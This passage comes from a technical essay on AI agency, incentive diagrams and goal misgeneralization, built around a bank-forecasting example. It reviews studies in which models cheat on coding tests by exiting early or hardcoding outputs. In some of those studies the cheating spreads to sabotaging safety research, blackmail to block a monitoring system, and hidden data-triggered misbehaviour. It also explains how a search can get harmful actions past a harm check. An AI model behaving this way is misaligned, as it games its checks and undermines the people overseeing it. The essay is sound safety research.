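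Critics of the 2025 version thought it drew the line between agents and non-agents too sharply. One, in the discussion under *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argued that something equivalent to a persistent goal can arise, without any hidden intention, wherever a system's model of the world fails to match reality. The person who posted the announcement answered that agency is a matter of degree, and that a system is less likely to be an agent the less its training depends on outcomes. Another commenter replied that a less agentic method might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra power could bring agency back. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure the net effect. The view that agency is a matter of degree seems more defensible, but it supports the claim that such training lowers risk, not the claim that it produces a disinterested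 predictor.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system that never acts cannot learn what causes what, because many causal models fit the same correlations. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to justify, such as that causes come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Scientist AI uses the first assumption, and its data can include experiments that people have run. Where the evidence fits two theories equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues say that the system averages over both and has no drive to find out which is right. That makes it safer, but probably less useful for research than a system that can run an experiment to decide between them.

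### Goals in the surrounding software

A critic of the 2025 version pointed out that a model trained on a fixed archive to grade chess moves would satisfy the requirement. Yet a few lines of code that always play the top-graded move would turn it into a chess player that tries to win. The condition on training does not limit what a predictor becomes once someone wraps it in a program with a goal.

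Bengio accepts this and intends to use it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, he says his earlier presentations put too much weight on the predictor being non-agentic. One can build an agent from an honest predictor's answers about how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal. The goals are then written down where people can read them. But the theorem doesn't cover agents built this way, and *AI Safety* (2026) treats the design as one layer that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

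The main difficulty is that a program can search for harmful actions that the harm check wrongly clears. Suppose the check wrongly clears one harmful action in a thousand. A program that proposes a thousand harmful actions and keeps whatever passes gets at least one through with probability 0.63. Bengio proposes that the predictor also estimate how far to trust each of its answers, so that the system can reject questions it cannot answer reliably. This removes the errors that the predictor can recognise as doubtful, but a search can still find those where it is confident and wrong. The paper argues that such errors become rare with enough computation, but it assumes that the predictor has converged on the questions it will face, and a program that keeps whatever passes will select for the questions the predictor gets wrong.

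## Drawing the diagram for a learned system

The network that grades chess moves is the same whether or not a program plays the moves it grades highest, so a designer can't work out from the network alone which diagram to draw. Someone has to specify what counts as the decision and the objective, and which variables belong in the graph. The bank forecaster example included all three from the start, but a trained network's weights, training record and outputs don't come with these labels.

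### The word, the answer or the training run

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. The decision in its diagram could be a single token, the whole answer, or the training process's choice of weights.

Suppose the bank forecaster writes two words, first "Danger" or "Update", then "run" or "calm". The score depends only on the second word, but either "Danger" or "run" is enough to frighten depositors.

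| Answer | Chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "Danger: run" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "Update: run" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "Danger: calm" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "Update: calm" | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the diagram treats the whole answer as the decision, there is an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the depositors. The two best answers each score 0.9, and either would score 0.3 if depositors responded as they would to "Update: calm".

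The diagram can instead treat each word as a separate decision. Once the system has written "Danger", depositors will be equally frightened whichever word follows, so the system has no ICI on them when it chooses the second word. It writes "run" because a run is already likely. It has no ICI on them when it chooses the first word either, because "run" is the best second word after either opening and frightens depositors by itself. An auditor who checked "Danger: run" word by word would therefore clear both words, although the answer causes the panic. Both words would fail the path test, since each affects depositors in some contexts.

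The training method usually settles whether to use the word or the answer. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so

$$\log \pi(\text{answer}) = \sum_i \log \pi(\text{word}_i \mid \text{earlier words}).$$

A method that raises the left-hand side in proportion to the answer's score therefore credits every word with the score of the whole answer. The decision here is the whole answer, even though the network produces one word at a time. Training to predict the next word of archived text instead scores each word against a text that already exists, and no path runs through depositors.

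The decision in the diagram can also be the training run. In the two-week version of the example, depositors' trust was worth 0.3 in the second week to a system that then chose the best forecast. Suppose a reckless first forecast loses that trust but scores 0.1 more in its own week than a measured one. If each forecast earns only its own week's score, the reckless one scores higher and there is no ICI on trust. If the designers instead train many copies and keep the weights with the highest total over both weeks, the copies that make the measured forecast score 0.2 higher, and there is an ICI on trust.

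### Finding the decision and the objective by experiment

The score that designers wrote may not be the system's objective, since a network may have learned to pursue something else. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose in *Discovering Agents* (2022) to identify both the decision and the objective by experiment. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

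Their method adds a *mechanism node* for each ordinary variable, which sets how that variable depends on its parents. The forecast's mechanism is the system's policy, the depositors' mechanism is the way they react, and the score's mechanism is the scoring rule. The system has no chance to adapt to a one-off change in an ordinary variable, but it can learn about a lasting change in a mechanism, just as a mouse that keeps returning to a maze can learn that the cheese has been moved for good.

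The algorithm has three steps:

1. Take each pair of nodes, mechanism nodes included. Fix all the others by intervention, vary one of the pair, and draw an arrow if the other responds.
2. Find the *terminal* arrows between mechanism nodes. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if V's mechanism still responds after W has lost its effect on other variables, and stops responding after V has lost its own effects.
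3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

If the bank's designers reverse the scoring rule to reward forecasts that fail, a score-maximiser switches from "run" to "calm", which now scores 0.3 against 0.1 for "run". It would not respond to such changes if its forecasts affected nothing. The score has no effects of its own to remove, so the arrow from the scoring rule to the forecasting policy is terminal. This makes the forecast a decision and the score its utility.

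The score-maximiser also switches to "calm" if depositors stop reading forecasts, so an arrow runs from the depositors' mechanism to the policy. But if the outcome no longer depended on the depositors, changes in how they react would not change the policy. The arrow is therefore not terminal, because the system responds to depositors only as a means, through their effect on the outcome.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding are that agents choose the best policy after every intervention, and that the experimenter can make any variable follow any rule. The first again requires perfect rationality. Without it, a weaker result holds, in which the method still finds the decisions but may also report false ones. The method can also go wrong when agents share a goal. If a person and a robot have the same utility, it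 reports one agent that makes all the decisions.

### Frozen weights, retraining and notices

An ordinary thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the trained weights do not.

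Take again the case where depositors stop reading forecasts, so that a run has probability 0.4 whatever the system publishes.

| System | Forecast after the change | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| network with frozen weights | "run", as before | no |
| the same network, retrained after the change | "calm" | the training process does |
| frozen language model that reads a notice of the change | possibly "calm" | depends on the diagram |

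The definition counts people as agents partly because someone can tell them in ordinary language that something has changed. A language model can also read such a notice, but the notice changes only its input, not the rule from inputs to outputs that its weights define. The policy has not changed if the diagram includes the notice as a variable that the system observes, but it has adapted if the notice is only the experimenter's way of informing the system.

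A switch to "calm" would also be weak evidence of reasoning, since the model may have learned that reassuring words go with such notices. A better test would vary the notice. A system that works out its best forecast should return to "run" if told that runs now happen in seven weeks out of ten whatever it publishes.

### Influence that the ordinary diagram misses

Mechanism nodes also show a gap in the path test. In 2021, Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed scoring a recommender on the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions, so no path to the score runs through their later opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the test's result depends on how the model was made. If the designers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how recommendations shift opinions would change the model, then the score, and then the recommender's policy. The recommender would be adapting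 to its own influence on people, although the ordinary diagram shows no incentive to influence them.

The same can happen to a path-specific objective for the bank. Suppose the designers estimate the depositors' default behaviour from weeks when the system published "run". The estimate is 0.9, so "run" is the best forecast. If depositors began to ignore forecasts, a new estimate would be 0.4 and the system would switch to "calm". It would be tracking their reactions through the scoring rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust the graphical test only when no mechanism except a decision's has an incoming arrow.

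Paul Christiano raised another difficulty, about *actor-critic* systems, in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. In a bank system, for example, the critic might estimate 0.9 for "run" and 0.7 for "calm", so the actor would publish "run". A reasonable-looking diagram treats only the critic as a decision-maker and scores it on accuracy. No path from the critic's estimate to its score then passes through the state of the world or the reward, so the path test finds no ICI on them, even though the system as a whole steers towards reward.

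The algorithm finds two agents in such a system, so the test for a single agent doesn't apply. A coarser diagram, in which one decision leads to the state and then to the reward, does show the incentive. Kenton and colleagues say a concept for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic, and they leave developing it to future work.

### Who chooses the variables

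The algorithm starts from a list of variables and the ability to intervene on each one. Critics object that this assumes much of the problem is already solved. The raw record of a training run has a variable for every weight at every step. "The forecast", "the depositors' trust" and "the critic's estimate" are summaries that a person has chosen, and an instruction to intervene on how a network evaluates depositors doesn't specify which weights to change.

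A badly chosen summary may have no definite effects. Total cholesterol, for example, combines LDL and HDL. If one raises the risk of heart disease and the other lowers it, the effect of raising the total depends on which one rises. In the bank example, a forecaster could express "run" as "some risk of a run" or "Danger: run", and depositors might well react differently. An arrow from "the forecast" to the depositors would then have no fixed meaning.

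One reply is to test whether every way of producing a given value of a summary variable has the same effect on the rest of the graph, a condition that Rubenstein and colleagues formalised in 2017. The test can rule out a bad variable, but it doesn't show how to construct a good one, and it needs a more detailed model that people already trust.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels depend on the choice of variables. In their example, the graph contains a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its reading is correct. The blueprint is then the decision and a correct reading is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, or the utility if the correctness of the reading is left out. They see no contradiction, since a designer chooses a blueprint to get a particular thermometer, and wants the thermometer in order to get correct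 readings. They advise modellers to include whatever they are worried about, and only variables that they know how to measure and change.

How much the objection matters depends on where the variable is. Test files, news feeds and a bank's cash are easy to define and alter, and a designer can study how a network responds to changes in them without touching its weights. The objection is more serious for anything inside the network and for a judge's trust, which may rise because she checked a ledger or because a confident tone lowered her guard.

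In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a language model draw an influence diagram from a description of its task and consult the diagram before it acts. In tests with risky code, an agent built on GPT-4o refused 46.9% of the cases with this method, against 30.8% with a prompt that told it to put safety first. The software that checks the diagrams catches loops and disconnected parts, but it can't check whether the arrows are correct. The result therefore shows that drawing a diagram can make a model more cautious, but it is little evidence of whether the diagram describes that model's own incentives.

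### Reading an objective off past answers

If experiments on a system are too expensive, an observer might try to infer its objective from a record of its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much such a record can establish under generous assumptions. The paper assumes that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chooses whatever that model predicts will score best. It also assumes that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watches the system, and that the observer sees the scores.

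Even then, behaviour in a new environment is often unpredictable. Suppose the bank forecaster's score depends on whether the bank fails, and in every recorded week the bank failed exactly when depositors withdrew en masse, with the usual probabilities of 0.9 after "run" and 0.3 after "calm". A new guarantee then stops all withdrawals. What the system should forecast depends on what it takes to be the cause of failure:

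| Believed cause of failure | Score of "run" under the guarantee | Score of "calm" under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| depositors' withdrawals | 0 | 1 |
| lenders who read the forecast | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Both beliefs fit the record, and both led to "run" every week.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when a record can rule out a decision d* in the new environment. With scores of 0 or 1 and no other observations, there must be another decision d for which

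$$P_d(z, Y=1) + P_{d^*}(z, Y=0) - 1 > 0.$$

Here Y is the score and z is the value the new environment imposes, in this case no withdrawals. The left-hand side is the smallest advantage of d over d* in any model consistent with the record. For "calm" over "run" it is 0.7 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.2, the gap in the lenders' row. Because this is negative, the observer can't rule out "run". At a much stronger bank, where depositors withdraw in 5% of weeks after "calm" and 10% after "run", it is 0.95 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.85, so any such system would forecast "calm" under the guarantee. The observer can make this kind of prediction when the new conditions were already common in the record.

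Records from several environments narrow the range. But the record rules out nothing if the system learns only that depositors will behave differently, and not how.

All of this assumes the observer knows the objective. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that pursues a hidden proxy instead. Suppose the observer knows only that the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the forecast succeeds. At the stronger bank, the smallest advantage of "calm" falls from 0.85 to 0.9 × 0.95 − 1 = −0.145, because the proxy might also be satisfied when "run" fails. The observer can therefore no longer rule out "run". With no assumption about the proxy, the smallest advantage is −1, the lowest possible value.

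In the original example, a forecaster whose goal is accuracy and one whose goal is bank runs would both publish "run" every week. To tell them apart, the designers need conditions in which the two goals lead to different outputs. Suppose a "run" forecast brings in the central bank, which cuts the chance of a run to 0.1, while the chance stays at 0.3 after "calm" and 0.4 after silence. The forecaster whose goal is accuracy switches to "calm", and the one whose goal is bank runs publishes nothing. But this experiment compares only two goals chosen in advance, and a third goal could also explain the forecasts in both conditions.

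### Measuring goal-directedness

Another approach takes the goal as given and measures how hard a system works towards it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully. With R for the return on a task, π for the model's policy, π₀ for random actions and π*_c for the best policy available to a system with abilities c, the measure is

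$$GD = \frac{E[R_\pi]-E[R_{\pi_0}]}{E[R_{\pi^*_c}]-E[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

A value of 1 means full use of the model's abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Its measurements had random errors of about 10%, but it could repeat them to improve its estimates. The researchers first tested how accurately the model estimated the height of a single block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured every block that carefully. Most of the eight models they tested in spring 2025 were not fully goal-directed, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. Because these models are now old, the method is more useful than their scores.

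In the bank example, the measure depends heavily on what the system is able to do. A random choice among the three outputs scores 0.53 on average. A system that could work out how depositors react but always publishes "calm" has a goal-directedness of (0.7 − 0.53)/(0.9 − 0.53), or about 0.45. If it could not work out their reactions, and "calm" were the best output it could find, its goal-directedness would be 1. Designers would prefer the system with the lower figure, which could frighten depositors for a better score but doesn't. Everitt and colleagues argue more generally that many ethical principles rely on partial goal-directedness, because the end doesn't justify every means.

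The measure also doesn't show whether a system would adapt. A network that learned by rote to publish "run" gets a perfect score on the original bank but would keep publishing "run" after depositors stopped reading.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this by altering the environment and by using *probes*, simple models trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The language model agent in the study coped with changes that left the task equally hard, and with tasks that required intermediate goals. But its behaviour changed when the task was harder or included irrelevant cues that looked like goals. A bank forecaster with the same sensitivity to cues might change its forecast because a prompt mentioned panic, even if none of its objectives involved depositors.

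## Whether a trained model has the incentives its training diagram shows

Suppose designers train the bank forecaster on a path-specific objective with silence as the default. No path in the diagram leads from the forecast through the depositors to the score, so there is no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the depositors. The designers would like to conclude that the trained network won't try to frighten them. That takes three premises:

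1. The diagram is right, so it shows every route by which a forecast can affect its score.
2. Training found a policy close to the best one for that objective.
3. Outside training, the network's behaviour still follows the same objective.

### Routes that nobody closed

The diagram is wrong if an answer can reach its score by a route that the designers overlooked. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built such routes into a training environment of 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. A program could still pass by exiting before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs, and the prompt hinted at these tricks. The researchers trained a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, on the problems by reinforcement learning. In the runs where the model took up the tricks, it ended up using them almost every time.

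Jose and Stastny also trained the model on a patched version of the environment in which the tricks failed. The resulting models did not learn to cheat, and they misbehaved less than the cheating models on later evaluations unrelated to programming. Removing the incentive also removed the behaviour in the MONA experiments. But Jose and Stastny had made the tricks possible themselves, so they knew exactly which ones to block.

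### What a nearly optimal policy can still do

Suppose the diagram is right, and training comes within 0.01 of the best average score. This limits how much score a network gives up for influence, but it doesn't limit how much influence the network has. At the original bank, the path-specific objective gives "calm" 0.6 and "run" 0.4. A network that publishes "run" in one week out of twenty, in order to start a panic, loses 0.2 in those weeks, or 0.01 on average. It stays within the margin, although it raises the chance of a run from 0.3 to 0.9 in those weeks. At a bank where silence leads to a run half the time, both forecasts score 0.5, so the network could start a panic every week without losing any score.

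Such ties can also arise when training language models. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they liked advice that would harm them. One, an aspiring fashion model, asks whether to start smoking to stay thin. A chatbot can please her by encouraging her to smoke, or by advising against it in a warm and personal way. If both answers earn the same reward, there is no ICI on her resolve not to smoke, because an optimal policy can leave it alone.

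Some models learned the harmful answers anyway. The last column below gives the correlation between model size and how much more harmfully a model treated gameable users than other users, across the 11 models.

| Setting | How the model can tell who is gameable | Harmful behaviour | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| therapy chatbot | the prompt describes the user's character | encourages a harmful habit | −0.84 |
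| general chatbot, personal advice | the style of the user's message | encourages a first harmful act | +0.81 |
| general chatbot, politics | the style of the user's message | echoes the user's views | +0.72 |

All the models within a setting had the same reward and therefore the same diagram, so the diagram cannot explain why they behaved differently. Eshuijs and colleagues trace the reversal between settings to features such as the therapist role and whether the model has to infer that a user is gameable. Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would learn to do harm.

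The training method also mattered. It reinforced only answers the model itself had produced, five for each prompt. If a model never tries a harmful answer, training cannot reinforce that answer, even if the objective would favour it. Eshuijs and colleagues found that this protection disappears when a model learns from answers it did not produce. Their experiments used simulated users and short training runs of 600 examples each, so they do not show what longer training would do. Within each family of models, the one with the highest reward in the therapy setting was also the most harmful, so the tie was probably not exact.

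### Aims that no reward taught

Cutting a path stops training from rewarding influence, but it does not penalise influence. A tendency to influence that the network already had can therefore survive wherever it does not lower the score.

Language models acquire many tendencies by learning to predict text, before anyone rewards their answers. Suppose the training text includes columns that a newspaper columnist wrote to start bank runs. A model that predicts these columns well can write new ones that frighten depositors, even though its training score never depended on what depositors did. If it also learned how the columnist chose his words, it can adapt a new column to whatever would alarm current readers.

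In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text alone can have this kind of effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data that differed in how much text about AI systems it contained and in how well those systems behaved. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave notably more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models are small, but they differed only in their training text, so the difference in behaviour did not come from a reward.

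### Goals that fitted only the training data

A network can do well in training by pursuing a different goal that happens to coincide with the objective during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, skilfully avoiding obstacles.

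Such an agent often runs into the coin by accident, so how often it gets the coin is a poor measure of what it has learned. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found other mismatches. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys, which were scarce in its training mazes. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

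*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes failures that occurred although the reward was correct in every case. Under its definition, the system must be able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting but behave in a way that fits some other goal. The network does not have to represent a goal internally. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order replaced the expert, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses.

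The same can happen to a forecaster whose training objective gives it no incentive to influence anyone. Suppose the designers train it only in weeks when nobody reads its forecasts. A run then has probability 0.4 whatever it outputs. Two goals fit this training equally well:

| Learned goal | Forecast in training | Forecast once depositors read it |
|---|---|---|
| match what would happen after silence | "calm" | "calm" |
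| pick the forecast most likely to come true | "calm" | "run" |

Both goals earn 0.6 in training. If the network can tell that depositors now read its forecasts, the second goal leads it to start a panic.

Training can rule out a mistaken goal if it includes cases where pursuing that goal lowers the score. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. The counterfactual oracle's random draw can also rule out a mistaken goal in the bank example. Because the draw comes after the answer, a network whose goal is to make its forecast come true must answer as if depositors will probably read it. It outputs "run", scores 0.4 in the hidden weeks instead of 0.6, and training corrects it. The designers have to think of the mistaken goal, or include enough variety to catch it by luck.

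### Cheating that spreads

Jose and Stastny built their environment to replicate a 2025 result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. In the replication, misbehaviour also rose as models learned to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. One evaluation gave the model a chance to use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system, and another gave it a chance to frame a colleague for a trading violation to expand its own role. Training rewarded neither act. Other replication attempts with open models have had mixed results, and some produced frequent cheating with no wider misbehaviour.

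Whether the misbehaviour spreads can depend on something that doesn't affect the score. In some runs, Jose and Stastny added a prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. Those models cheated too, but they did about as well on the wider evaluations as models that had never learned to cheat. The added prompt didn't change the reward a given program earned, so the paths from program to score were the same.

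Jose and Stastny then tried to instil the same idea before training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards the model described cheating favourably, even when challenged, and approved more of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, its misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misbehaviour.

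A model's stated attitude to cheating was therefore a poor predictor of what it would learn from cheating. This evidence comes from one model and one environment, and a larger or more specific set of documents might have worked better.

### Criteria that need no optimiser

Behavioural tests don't depend on the three premises, because they apply to a network whatever its training objective was. One is the counterfactual invariance of Veitch and colleagues, which requires the output to stay the same when a forbidden cause of the input varies. Designers can enforce a statistical pattern in its place, but that pattern holds over groups of texts and doesn't guarantee invariance for each one. For example, a judge who passes half of the calmly worded answers and half of the forceful ones satisfies the pattern of equal pass rates, even if changing the tone of any single answer would reverse her verdict.

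A designer can also write altered versions of some texts. Veitch and colleagues marked the words "the" and "a" in product reviews so that the marks were related to the reviews' scores, trained classifiers to predict the scores, and then switched the marks in the test reviews. A training penalty that suited the causal structure of the data reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%. The wrong penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, with a loss of accuracy. When they swapped positive and negative adjectives in natural reviews, the wrong penalty made one classifier more sensitive to the swap.

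A system that always gives the same output passes an invariance test, so a useful test also varies something that *should* change the output. For the bank, the forbidden cause is how strongly depositors react to forecasts, and the permitted one is the bank's own condition. The weaker bank in the table has a 0.55 probability of a run if the system stays silent.

| System | Original bank, depositors react | Original bank, depositors ignore forecasts | Weaker bank, depositors react |
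|---|---|---|---|
| follows the path-specific objective | "calm" | "calm" | "run" |
| maximises its ordinary score | "run" | "calm" | "run" |
| always outputs "calm" | "calm" | "calm" | "calm" |

Only the system in the top row ignores the depositors' reactions and responds to the bank's condition. Its honest forecast still causes a panic at the weaker bank. The test doesn't detect this side effect because it only checks whether the forecast depends on depositors' reactions.

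### Resist and Update

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, apply a two-sided test of this kind to language models that give in to insistent users. A model should *resist* pressure by giving the answer it would give without the pressure, and *update* by changing its answer when the evidence warrants it.

A user's disagreement may be either pressure or evidence. Yang and Yeung separate the two by stating how reliable the user is, in puzzles where the right probability is known. Suppose the evidence makes A four times as likely as B, and the user insists on B. If the user is right nine times in ten, the odds of A to B become 4 to 9 and the model should switch to B. If the user is right only half the time, the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the model should keep A. In their tests, pressure changed 77% of the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, while changing the prompt's style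 or the prestige of its source changed none.

They then located where the model settles on its answer. Copying internal activity at a late layer from a run with the opposite answer reversed the model's answer 95% of the time, while copying from a run with the same answer did so 3% of the time. Their method, the *clamp*, uses two runs:

1. Rewrite the prompt to remove the pressure but keep the evidence, and record the model's internal activity at the layers where it settles on an answer.
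2. Run the original prompt and overwrite the activity at those layers with the recorded activity.

This is close to a path-specific objective with the rewritten prompt as the default. But it changes the model's answer at run time, whereas a path-specific objective changes how answers are scored during training.

| Method | Resist | Update |
|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| fine-tuning to resist pressure only | 1.00 | 0.01 |
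| pushing activity in one fixed direction | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| clamp with two runs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| trained version that needs one run | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The fine-tuned model had learned never to change its answer, which a test of resistance alone would not have shown. The clamp's perfect resistance is not very impressive, because resistance means agreeing with the answer given without pressure, and the clamp copies in the activity that produces that answer. Publishing the answer to the rewritten prompt would give much the same result. Yang and Yeung call the clamp an upper bound rather than a deployed solution. The last row is a better guide to what a model could do without the extra run.

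The clamp also gave perfect scores on the puzzles with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the three families gave in to pressure 58% to 90% of the time, and the clamp prevented every such change. When reliable corrections competed with a user's wrong suggestion, it raised the share of corrections that the models followed:

| Model | Without the clamp | With the clamp |
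|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Only about a third of these corrections included a worked solution, and the others merely cited a source.

The method requires a prompt whose pressure and evidence can be separated. A truthful report that customers withdrew a tenth of a bank's deposits on Friday may be both, so whoever rewrites the prompt has to decide how much of the report's effect is legitimate. Yang and Yeung have not tested models with more than 8 billion parameters. Their test also covers only a user's influence on the model, so a model could pass it and still publish self-fulfilling forecasts. The bank test varies the depositors' reactions for this reason.

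### Inputs that nobody tested

Tests can disprove a model's invariance with one changed answer, but they cannot prove it, however many answers stay the same. If a model passes all 300 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 10,000 failures a day for a system that gives a million daily answers. This bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests.

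In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes. 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the other 80% were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions, but it gave some when the questions mentioned the sea. For example, 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none for a user bored on a road trip.

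GPT-4o trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. Asking for answers as a Python string, which resembles the code it was trained on, raised the rate to 25%. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations still showed the effect.

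Inoculation prompts left a similar gap, because sentences that resembled the inoculation prompt could set off misbehaviour even if they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when models learned from their own answers, as they do in reinforcement learning. The experiments were small, used artificial data, and trained the models on example answers, not on rewards. Even so, they make the good results of Jose and Stastny's inoculated models less reassuring for prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt.

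Testers can look for such triggers by adding features of the training data to their prompts, if they know what the data contained. Dubiński and colleagues found the fishing-trip question easily because they had written the recipes themselves. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, and Bengio and colleagues cite recent evidence that models can do this. They also argue that dangerous predictors are rare, in an attempt to cover untested inputs by theory.
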